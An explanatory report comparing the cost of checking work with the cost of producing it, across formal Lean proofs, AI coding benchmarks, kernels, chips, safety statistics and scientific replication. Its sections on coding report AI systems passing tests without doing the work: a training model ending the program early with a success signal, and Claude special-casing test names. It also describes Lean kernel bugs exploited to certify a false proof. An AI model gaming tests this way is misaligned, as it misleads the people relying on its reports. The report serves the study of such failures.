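Andrew Sutherland of MIT published timings as the checks finished, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A checker called con-leche took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads, or about 3.5 thread-hours. Another, nanoda, took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads. Compiling a proof of this size takes far more computation. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the Fermat proof, which is somewhat shorter at 13 million lines, took 5 hours 52 minutes to compile on 96 cores. The last column of the table assumes that renting one thread or core costs 5 cents an hour.

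| Check | Thread-hours or core-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann proof, con-leche | 3.5 | $0.17 |
| Riemann proof, nanoda | 37 | $1.85 |
| Fermat proof, compiling from source | 563 | $28 |

Con-leche needs about 50 GB of memory, and the full comparator procedure needs about 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space. Most laptops don't meet these requirements, but a rented server can.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows what the proof cost to produce. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing it took. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the timeline in the announcement runs from 6 October to 16 November. Even if the whole effort had cost only $10,000, which is almost certainly far too low, r for the nanoda check would be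 about 0.0002.

That figure excludes the experts' time and the years of work that went into Mathlib and the checkers. As with a test suite, that work is spread over every proof that uses them. The experts needed little time in this case only because the statement was already in the library.

### What people still have to read

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, a little under half of them with some Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results, and some of it covers only intermediate steps. Still, a reader who saw that a paper came with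 machine-checked code could easily have assumed more. (OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code.)

A Lean expert can usually spot such a mismatch quickly, unless the statement depends on definitions that Mathlib lacks. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in Lean takes more than 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. At a minute per line, a specialist would need 93 hours to read them. At $100 an hour, that comes to $9,300, thousands of times what it cost to run nanoda on the Riemann proof.

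Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all of Axiom's definitions carefully, and he considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the definitions are right. If one definition described the wrong group, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no valid proof of it could exist. But this reasoning doesn't cover definitions that are too broad. If one entry on the list accidentally matched every finite simple group, the theorem would be true but trivial. Somebody still has to read the definitions to rule that out.

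### Kernel bugs and verified checkers

For many years people found very few bugs that could make Lean accept a false theorem. In 2026 AI models became good at finding them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) describes a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker had to run malicious code in the same process as the kernel, and comparator already protected against that.

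Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it's even and tripling it and adding 1 when it's odd. The proof had no gaps marked `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. It relied on another bug in the kernel, in how it handled a complicated kind of definition. Lean's developers fixed the bug an hour after someone reported it, according to the account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

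Comparator did not protect against this bug. The independent checker nanoda did not have it, but The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) warns that a single proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda, as Kumar had demonstrated. If two checkers each accepted one false proof in a thousand, and their failures were independent, both would accept only one in a million. That calculation does not hold when someone is deliberately looking for a false proof that both will accept.

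A more thorough remedy is to prove the checker itself correct. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how this concern led to con-leche, a checker that was ready just in time for the Riemann proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory. Users still have to trust the hardware and the software that runs the checker, but they no longer have to trust that the checker itself was programmed without mistakes. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being explicitly asked.

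False alarms occur, but they take little effort to resolve. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron could not check the Riemann proof because they did not support one of its definitions. Another checker, lean4lean, stopped on five of the 175,187 modules when it reached its default step limit, and accepted all five after Sutherland raised the limit.

### When the machine has to check every case

A formal check can take a lot of code and computing time when the proof is mostly calculation. Shortly before Alpöge's announcement, another group had used Lean to prove the Riemann hypothesis up to height 10⁸, meaning for every zero at most 100 million above the horizontal axis. The proof took more than 6 million modules, 240 million lines of code and over 240,000 CPU hours on a supercomputer, according to the group's figures, quoted on Mastodon by TheHigherGeometer (2026).

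The standard formula for counting zeros gives about 248 million in that range, so the build took roughly 3.5 seconds of processor time per zero. In total, it took more than 400 times as much processor time as compiling the Fermat proof, and would cost about $12,000 at 5 cents per processor-hour. Alpöge's proof covers all heights with one general argument, so a computer can check this much stronger result without going through the zeros. The length of a theorem's statement is therefore a poor guide to how much processor time it takes to check.

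### Refereeing, and who pays for formalisation

Most mathematicians still write proofs for human readers, and journals ask other mathematicians to referee them. Referees often cannot verify every step, as Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) note in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*. Many try only to convince themselves that a paper's methods are strong enough to give its results. This works well on the whole, but wrong proofs are still published, and sometimes the statements they claim to prove are false. The Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky observed that a technical argument is especially unlikely to be checked in detail if its author is trusted and it resembles arguments known to be correct. Refereeing takes little work compared with writing a paper, partly because it catches only some of the errors.

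Important results get much closer attention, which takes time. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Several mathematicians examined it intensively, and after two months one of them asked a question that exposed a critical gap. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Wiles then spent a year trying to repair it, at first alone and later with Richard Taylor, and the corrected proof appeared in May 1995.

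AI can also speed up this kind of reading. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a human, Alessandro Masullo, appeared online. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

Formalising a proof moves most of the work from the checker to the producer. Once an author supplies the Lean code, a referee needs to read only the final statements and any new definitions, a few dozen lines for a typical paper according to Gloeckle and colleagues. The author has to spell out every step, including those a human reader would fill in without noticing, and sometimes has to formalise earlier results the paper depends on.

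Until recently, formalising a proof was so laborious that people did it only for a few landmark theorems. Gloeckle and colleagues had AI agents formalise a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages. Some agents wrote the statements, others proved them, and reviewers compared the statements with the book. The job took a week and cost about $100,000, or $200 a page. The team estimates that paying human experts would have cost at least as much. At that rate, formalising a 40-page paper would cost $8,000. A referee who spent 30 hours on the same paper, at $100 an hour, would cost $3,000 and probably miss more errors.

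The textbook was a favourable case, because Mathlib already contained the material it builds on. The Fermat proof rests on thousands of pages of research, most of which nobody had formalised. Buzzard had received £1 million to work on a formalisation for five years, and had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. In August 2026 Claude proved the whole theorem in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens (the units of text that a model produces). At $50 per million tokens, the output would cost $300,000, not counting the text the model had to read. That is about $2,300 for each of the 129 pages in Wiles's paper, more than ten times the rate for the textbook. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard wonders whether Anthropic spent more than the £1 million he received.

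On these assumptions, formalising Wiles's proof before checking it would cost a referee at least $300,000. If the author supplied the formal version, compiling it would cost $28.

Even with a reliable final check, the producer can waste a lot of work. Claude's agents split the Fermat proof into about 30,000 statements and proved them separately. The kernel would never accept a proof of a false statement, but an agent might spend days trying to prove one, so other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, a false lemma passed one of these reviews because the reviewer had reasoned through a case instead of computing it. Another agent did the computation and found a counterexample before anyone had started on the proof.

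Formal proofs also need maintenance. When the Fermat project moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 5,672 of its 29,511 proof files (19%) needed individual repair. Without those repairs, the proof would not have compiled in the new version.

### Correct proofs that nobody understands

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Association for Human Mathematics, a group critical of AI companies' role in mathematics, objected that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it. The *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also says that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof the next day, on evidence stronger than any referee's report could be, though the association was right that nobody understood it.

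Alpöge released no paper for human readers because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide that the mathematician Michael Rubinstein wrote with several AI models in the first days after the announcement. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, none of which it proves outright. On 25 November a 76,000-line Lean proof appeared, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed it too. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts that the proof has passed formal verification but expects the path to human understanding to be arduous. Its rules for the $1 million prize require broad acceptance as well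 as correctness.

How much this matters depends on what people want from a proof. A mathematician who uses the Riemann hypothesis as a step in another argument only needs to know that it is true, but generalising the proof or reusing its ideas requires understanding it. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise results on packing spheres in higher dimensions that a team of mathematicians was already working on. Nobody seriously doubted the theorems, so the team wanted code that others could build on. They tried to clean up the AI's version, found this more trouble than it was worth, and threw it away.

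## What does it cost to check software and other engineering work?

Mathematicians can usually state a theorem exactly before anyone proves it. Software seldom has such a complete specification, so programmers mostly check it by trying examples. A unit test runs a small piece of a program, often a single function, on a chosen input and compares the output with the one the programmer expects. To test a function that recognises leap years, a programmer might check that it returns "yes" for 2024, "no" for 2023 and "yes" for 2000. A computer can run all three tests in well under a millisecond.

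A leap-year function can pass tests on years such as 2024 and 2000 and still be wrong. One that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 passes, but it wrongly counts 1900 as a leap year, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. Adding a test for 1900 would catch that mistake, but it would not catch a function that answers "yes" to 2024 and 2000 and "no" to every other year. A programmer could test every year up to 9999 in a moment, but few functions have so few inputs. A function that takes two 64-bit whole numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs, far too many to try.

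The programmer also needs a way to know the right output, which software engineers call a test oracle. For the year 1500, the right answer depends on whether the function should follow the Julian calendar, in which 1500 was a leap year, or extend the modern calendar backwards. Microsoft Excel treats 1900 as a leap year for compatibility with the older spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3, which did the same. A tester with a correct calendar would report this as a bug, but Excel's developers have chosen to keep it.

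### Code that passes its tests and is still wrong

SWE-bench Verified, the cleaned-up set of 500 tasks, gives an AI system a project's code and a report of a real bug. The system writes a patch without seeing the tests that will be used to check it. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug. A patch that breaks something elsewhere can therefore pass.

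In that study, researchers ran all the available developer tests on 877 passing patches from three AI systems, and the tests rejected 68 of them (7.8%). Their tool, PatchDiff, also looked for inputs on which an AI patch behaved differently from the developers' patch, and found some for 260 of the 877. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, two thirds of the sample, because even with the input and both outputs in front of them they didn't know which behaviour the project required.

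*SWE-ABS* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in such tests. Some never run the code that the patch affects, and others run it but accept output that only looks right. To address both, the team used AI to write stronger tests, which rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before. The patches came from the 30 highest-scoring entries on the benchmark, and all 30 changed rank, according to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026). The team first had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks, because those tests required code to match quirks of the developers' own fix.

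In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) used an AI auditor to write new tests for each patch. The auditor counted the tests that the developers' patch passed and the AI's patch failed. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0% of the 500 tasks according to the official tests, but 58.2% after the audit, which overturned nearly a third of the passing patches. Some of the overturned patches may be acceptable alternatives, since the audit assumes that the developers' patch is always right.

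For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR recruited four maintainers (the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project) from three of the projects in the benchmark. They reviewed patches by five AI models without being told who had written them. To measure how consistent such reviews are, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of those. After adjusting for this, METR found that they would have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

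| Further check | Passing patches examined | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All available developer tests (PatchDiff study) | 877 | 8% |
| Stronger AI-written tests (*SWE-ABS*) | 11,041 | 20% |
| AI auditor (Ma and colleagues) | 425 | 32% |
| Maintainers (METR) | 265 | about half, after adjustment |

The rows involve different models and standards, so they don't measure a single error rate. The maintainers rejected some patches for failing to fix the bug or breaking other code, and others for poor style. The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and each model had one attempt with no chance to respond to feedback. Better prompting or a second attempt might have fixed many of the patches. But a team that merged these patches because they had passed would have accepted a lot of code that its maintainers did not want.

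### The cost of good tests

Tests also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix fails unless its author happens to choose the same name. The 138 tasks were not a random sample, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. But the audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed, compared with the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated.

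OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. If each review took an hour and an engineer costs $100 an hour, the reviews cost $143,000, though the tests themselves cost very little to run. AI agents reviewed the same tasks and found most of the same problems, but they were less likely to notice tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The agents named this as the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%.

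Writing tests that match what maintainers want takes even more work. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) presents a benchmark of 150 tasks from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing tests and other criteria for a change they would accept. At $100 an hour, that is more than $4,000 per task. A ten-minute test run on a machine that rents for a cent a minute costs 10 cents, so preparing one task costs more than 40,000 test runs.

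Some of the criteria cover problems that ordinary tests would miss. One task is to send every warning a program prints through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of each multi-line warning through the function and printed the other lines directly. The output is identical, so a test of the output passes. But if somebody later changes the function to write warnings to a file, the file will contain only the first line of each warning.

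### Solutions that satisfy only the tests

Developers often train coding models by trial and error. The model makes many attempts, a program runs the tests, and training makes attempts like those that passed more likely. The leap-year function that recognises only 2024 and 2000 therefore gets the same reward as a correct one. What the model learns depends partly on which kind of solution it produces more often, and wrong solutions that pass the tests can be much more common than correct ones. Wu and colleagues cite an analysis of two older code-repair programs in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude.

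A model can also learn to interfere with the tests. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model in training had learned to end the program early with a signal that means success, so the remaining tests never ran.

The problem can arise without any training, when an AI system keeps revising its work against tests it can see. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks in which an AI system wrote patches, ran them against AI-written tests and revised those that failed. The researchers then ran hidden tests on the patches that passed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, revision raised the number of patches that passed the visible tests from 229 to 251, and the number of those that failed the hidden tests rose from 50 to 64. Revision was still useful because it produced more working patches, but most of the additional passes were false (14 of 22 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and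 13 of 22 with GPT-4o).

In *Against Vibes*, the programming-language researcher William Bowman describes prompting Claude Opus 4.6 for eight hours to get a translation program that passed its tests. But the code treated specific names from the tests as special cases. Bowman could see this just by reading it, and estimated that a correct version would take 300 to 400 lines and less than eight hours to write.

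Keeping some tests hidden from the AI system helps, as long as they stay hidden. If a programmer runs the hidden tests, tells the system which ones failed and asks for another attempt, the system will be working to pass those tests too. Somebody then has to write new hidden tests to check the result reliably.

### What human reviewers catch

Human review is the usual way to check what tests do not cover. Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues found in *Modern Code Review* (2018) that developers at Google spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing one another's code. If they spend 16 hours a week writing code, r is about 0.2 for review.

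Much of the effort in code review goes into keeping code readable. Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius (2009) classified the defects that reviewers found and judged that about three quarters made the code harder to understand or change without affecting its visible behavior. Running the program would not have revealed these defects.

Reviewers seem to miss many security flaws. Anne Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none of them found all seven. Reviewers also often disagree about ordinary bugs. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five independent judgements for each. All five agreed on only 62% of the patches. METR's maintainers would have rejected a third of the patches their own projects had merged, but they were probably no less consistent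 than most reviewers.

Reviewers often rely on their familiarity with the author instead of reading a change closely. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an analysis of 659,501 pull requests (proposed changes) in which an author's previous dealings with a project raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. Relying on familiarity saves time and usually works. But in 2024, a contributor who had spent about two years earning the trust of the small project behind xz, a widely used compression tool, released a version with a backdoor. The engineer Andres Freund found it after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second too long.

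### Reviewers and the flood of AI contributions

A pull request used to show that somebody had put in some work. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, describes how this changed for Apache DataFusion, an open-source database engine. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. If each took half an hour to review, a maintainer would need six hours, more than twice as long as the account took to submit them. Capacity for automated tests also ran short, and some jobs waited more than seven hours to start.

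DataFusion now limits most contributors to three open pull requests at a time and runs the tests on the contributors' own computing allowance. Both rules shift the burden back to contributors. The second rule brought test runs back down to minutes, but the number of open pull requests was still climbing in December.

Maintainers of other projects report the same pressure. In a Linux Foundation survey, 234 contributors and maintainers estimated that about a quarter of incoming pull requests were low-quality or AI-generated (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). Maintainers of large projects put the share at nearly a third and named burnout as their main worry. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) counted only pull requests that maintainers had explicitly flagged as slop. The number rose from mid-2025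 and peaked in May 2026, and the submitters had disclosed their use of AI in just 14% of cases.

AI also speeds up review, though slightly less than it speeds up writing. People in the survey who used AI said it roughly halved their writing time and cut their review time by a little over 40%. If both figures are right, r rises by up to a fifth. It rises far more when the author hardly looks at the code and the reviewer reads all of it.

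Projects often close AI pull requests without judging whether they are correct. Among the 600 rejected pull requests examined in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), the main reason was abandonment by reviewers, while failed builds or tests accounted for 17%. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), only 35.7% of 353 rejections involved a visible failure by the AI agent. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which acceptance was a poor guide to the quality of the code afterwards.

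Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher, argues that people should stop reviewing AI output because reviewers who face unlimited output eventually approve everything. He thinks the only stable arrangement is for AI to review what AI writes. Lamb has seen maintainers approve changes apparently because a coding agent had approved them, and thinks the code got worse. Monperrus is right about the volume, and AI reviewers already find most known bugs in some tests. But much of what Lamb rejects is correct code that solves the wrong problem or a problem nobody has. To catch such code, an AI reviewer would need to know what the project's users want, which in many projects nobody has written down.

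The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, shows that better AI can reduce the burden of checking. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described it as overwhelmed by worthless AI-written vulnerability reports in 2025. By April 2026 these had stopped, and he was receiving more and more very good reports, almost all written with AI. The project had also stopped paying for reports, as *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (2026) notes, so better models may not be the only reason for the change.

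### Proving an operating system kernel correct

Some programs matter so much that testing and review are not enough. One is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had proved its code correct against a formal specification, using Isabelle, a proof assistant that, like Lean, checks every step.

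The seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and took roughly 2.2 person-years to design and write. The proof that the code meets its specification ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including 9 spent on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The proof therefore took about 9 times as much work as the kernel, or 5 times if the reusable tools and libraries are left out. The team expected a second kernel of the same kind to need 6 person-years of proof, which would lower the ratio to a little under 3.

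In return, the team found 144 defects in the C code through the proof, on top of the 16 that testing had found. The proof also covers every input, but only under assumptions such as the hardware working as described. It does not rule out attacks that infer secrets from how long an operation takes.

AI may have removed most of this cost. By the estimate given earlier, Claude's Fermat proof cost about $300,000 in output for 13 million lines, or 2.3 cents a line. At that price, a proof of 200,000 lines, the length of the human one, would cost $4,600, and one ten times as long would cost $46,000. The human proof took 11 person-years, which at $150,000 each come to $1.65 million. This comparison extrapolates from mathematics, where Claude's agents had a published proof to follow. If AI writes the kernel too, production also gets cheaper, so r falls by a smaller percentage than the cost of the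 proof does.

Writing the specification remains difficult. Ma and colleagues used AI to build formal specifications and proofs for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One task is to fix a chart that cuts off part of its data. Its specification requires every data point to lie inside the frame and each side of the frame to touch the outermost point. Without the second requirement, a program could satisfy the specification by drawing an enormous frame.

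Claude Opus 4.8 solved about 95% of the tasks by the official tests when given a correct specification, compared with 85% without one. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one. In a separate test, only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an AI audit. Those that failed usually covered only some of the functions a fix had to get right. Requiring a proof as well made little difference to the success rate. In this experiment, AI could prove that code met a specification but often failed to work out what the specification should be.

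### Chips, where a mistake is expensive to fix

A software company can send out a correction overnight, but a chip maker that finds a serious flaw after manufacture may have to make the chip again, which takes months and often costs millions of dollars. Chip makers therefore do far more checking beforehand. In Wilson Research Group's industry surveys, conducted every two years for what is now Siemens EDA, verification typically takes more than half of a project's time, and designers also spend nearly half of their hours on it. By this measure, r for an average chip is 1 or somewhat more.

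The cost of checking is higher for processors. In *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, Kruer gives an anecdotal figure of about three specification and validation engineers for every designer, and cites the 2022 Wilson survey for ratios as high as five to one. Kruer adds that engineers usually have to revise the specification because of what they learn while building the chip.

All this checking still misses errors. In the 2022 survey, only 24% of projects got a working chip from the first manufacturing run, and in 2024 14% did. A high r therefore does not guarantee high recall, but it does show how much companies will pay for checking when a missed error delays them by months.

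### Failures too rare to see in a test

Some products work nearly every time, and the important question is how often they fail. Suppose that each trial independently has a probability x of failing. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − x)^n, which is very close to e^(−nx) when x is small. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below x, a tester needs enough trials that a product with a rate of x would get through them all no more than 5% of the time:

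e^(−nx) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20)/x ≈ 3/x.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Whether the 3/x trials are affordable depends on how quickly the tester can run them.

| Failure | Rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program crash | 1 in a million runs | 3 million runs | 8 hours, at 10 milliseconds a run |
| Wrong division by a processor | 1 in 9 billion divisions | 27 billion divisions | 4.4 hours on the finished chip |
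| Road death | 1.2 per 100 million miles | 250 million miles | 3.4 years, for 1,000 cars driving 200 miles a day |
| Catastrophic failure of an aircraft system | 1 in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | 342 years, for 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop |

The second row is a real case. In 1994 Intel estimated that its Pentium processor gave a slightly wrong answer to one in 9 billion random divisions, and it set aside $475 million to deal with the flaw. A 66-megahertz Pentium takes about 39 clock cycles to divide, so a finished chip could have run the 27 billion divisions in an afternoon. Before manufacture, however, engineers have to simulate the chip, and at 1,000 simulated cycles a second the same test would have taken 33 years. To check for rare arithmetic errors, chip makers now often use formal proofs, which cover every input without running any of them.

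The third row uses the approximate death rate on American roads in 2024. Waymo's driverless cars had driven more than 270 million miles by June 2026. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 3.2 deaths over that distance, with about a 4% chance of causing none. Waymo's record would therefore have just passed the test if its cars had been involved in no deaths.

Somebody has to decide which deaths count. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco crashed into a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. Excluding this death seems fair if the aim is to count deaths caused by Waymo's software, but the national figure includes deaths of the same kind. If this death is counted, the multiplier in the rule rises from 3 to about 4.7, and the test requires nearly 400 million miles.

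The national rate may also be the wrong standard, because it includes rural roads and drunk drivers. If careful drivers on the same city streets cause half as many deaths per mile, showing that Waymo does better takes 500 million miles with no deaths. Waymo updates its software, so miles driven by an old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. Waymo's own analysis of those 270 million miles, which Fortune reported in November 2026, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. American roads see more than 40 injury crashes for every fatal one, so testing the injury rate takes only about 6 million miles. A car that avoids most injury crashes probably avoids many fatal ones, but fatal crashes are a different kind of crash, and checking the death rate directly will take hundreds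 of millions more miles.

### What makes a property cheap to check

Suppose a programmer adds a feature that lets customers log in through a link in an email. A test can confirm within a second that the link works, works only once and expires after 15 minutes. These checks take little effort because someone can state each requirement exactly, each involves only a few functions, and the result comes back at once. If any of those conditions isn't met, checking takes more effort.

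Security does not meet the second condition. An attacker may get the link through a part of the system that the programmer never touched, such as a log file that records every email. Showing that the feature is secure means ruling out every attack, including those nobody has thought of. seL4's developers were able to do this for one small program under a stated list of assumptions, but few companies have tried it for a whole product.

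Whether code will be easy to maintain depends on changes that nobody has asked for yet, so the test may come years later. Reviewers make an educated guess, as they did with the warnings that bypassed the new function. Even in hindsight, researchers have trouble judging maintainability. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) observes that most studies of AI code stop before a project accepts the code, and that findings about code already in use depend on how researchers measure survival.

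If the link fails for one customer in 10 million, the programmer needs about 30 million trial logins to rule that out. An automated test can run these overnight if the failure comes from the code alone, but the trials need real customers if it comes from an unusual combination of phone, mail service and network. Some properties can't be confirmed by inspecting the finished software, such as the absence of a risk of legal claims over its code. Bowman gives the example of a company that forbids its engineers to contribute to open-source projects in order to reduce that risk.

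Producers can make some of this checking easier. One DataFusion contributor submitted a behaviour change with more than 1,200 lines of code and tests, which Lamb found hard to verify. After several revisions, the project merged a 191-line version whose tests showed the change clearly enough for a reviewer to follow.

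## What does it cost to check an experimental result?

Unlike a code reviewer, who can run a patch, a reader who doubts an experiment has only the author's account of it. Finding out whether the effect is real usually requires a replication, which means repeating the study with new data.

### What a paper leaves out

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser, the TEA laser. None of them got one working from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had learned unwritten details from people who had already built one.

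Researchers in the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which included the cimetidine study, had the same difficulty on a larger scale. They selected 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers, and Errington and colleagues report that none was described fully enough to repeat without asking the original researchers. Some papers left out how many cells the researchers injected into each mouse or which days they measured the tumours. For 68% of the experiments, the project team couldn't get any of the original data, even in summary form. For 32%, the original researchers didn't reply or were no help.

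### How many subjects a replication needs

A replication often needs more subjects than the original study, and a standard formula shows why. Suppose researchers compare a treated group with an untreated one. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within each group. The number of subjects needed in each group is approximately

n = 2(z_a + z_b)²/d².

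The term z_a sets how often the test indicates an effect when there is none, and is 1.96 for the usual 5% rate. The term z_b sets the power, the chance of detecting an effect of size d if it exists, and is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%.

To detect an effect of d = 0.5 with 80% power, researchers need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/0.25, or about 63 subjects per group. If a study of this size found an effect of 0.5 but the true effect is 0.25, a team that wants a 90% chance of detecting the true effect needs 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)²/0.0625, or about 336 per group. If cost is proportional to the number of subjects, the cost ratio r is 5.3. Most of the increase comes from halving d, which quadruples the required sample size.

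Published effects are often overestimates, because significant results are easier to publish. With 63 subjects per group, an observed effect must be at least 0.35 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.25, every significant result in the expected direction overestimates it by at least 40%. A team that repeats the study with 63 subjects per group has only about a 29% chance of detecting the effect.

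Noisier measurements, like those of the untreated tumours in the cimetidine replication, also raise the cost. If the standard deviation doubles in both groups, the effect size d halves, and the team needs four times as many mice.

An extreme case is the replication of Ellen Langer's 1975 study "The Illusion of Control", about people who behave as if they could influence chance events. According to Good Science Project's *Back and Forth on the Value of Replication*, the 2021 replication had more than 10,800 participants, 17 times as many as the original, and did not support the original finding.

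### Where the cancer project's time and money went

The cancer biology project completed about a quarter of the experiments it selected.

| Stage | Experiments remaining |
|---|---|
| Selected from the papers | 193 |
| Kept after exchanges with the original researchers | 110 |
| Submitted to a journal as a detailed plan | 97 |
| Plan accepted | 87 |
| Laboratory work started | 76 |
| Completed | 50 |

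Many experiments were dropped before lab work began because materials were unavailable or the expected cost had risen. In one case, the original researchers agreed to share a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, but the legal agreement was still unfinished after more than a year, so the team remade it from scratch.

Of the 76 experiments that started, 51 needed changes to plans that experts had already reviewed, and the teams could make all the changes in only 21 of those. One experiment called for giving mice a drug once their cancer cells, engineered to glow, gave off a set amount of light. The disease progressed, but the light never appeared. The team had to select brighter cells and run a pilot study to find a new schedule before it could test the drug.

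Another experiment was meant to test whether brain tumours grow some of their own blood vessels. The plan required at least 80% of the cancer cells to carry an added gene. The team made several attempts, with new cells, new plasmids and advice from the original researchers, but never reached 80%. As costs rose, it stopped the check without getting a result.

An average replication took 197 weeks, with 90 spent on laboratory work and the other 107 on planning, peer review, preparation, analysis and writing. The project initially budgeted $25,000 per paper but spent $52,574, according to Errington and colleagues. As costs rose, it had to drop some of the papers. Grens, in *Reproducibility Initiative Shrinks*, reports an early cut from 50 papers to 37.

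The $52,574 figure is the total of $1,524,640 divided by the 29 papers whose replication plans were accepted, although the paper's discussion describes it as a cost per experiment. Dividing the total by the 50 completed experiments gives about $30,500 per experiment. The total includes money spent on experiments that were never finished, but leaves out the cost of the project's own staff and the materials that suppliers donated.

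### Replication costs compared with the original

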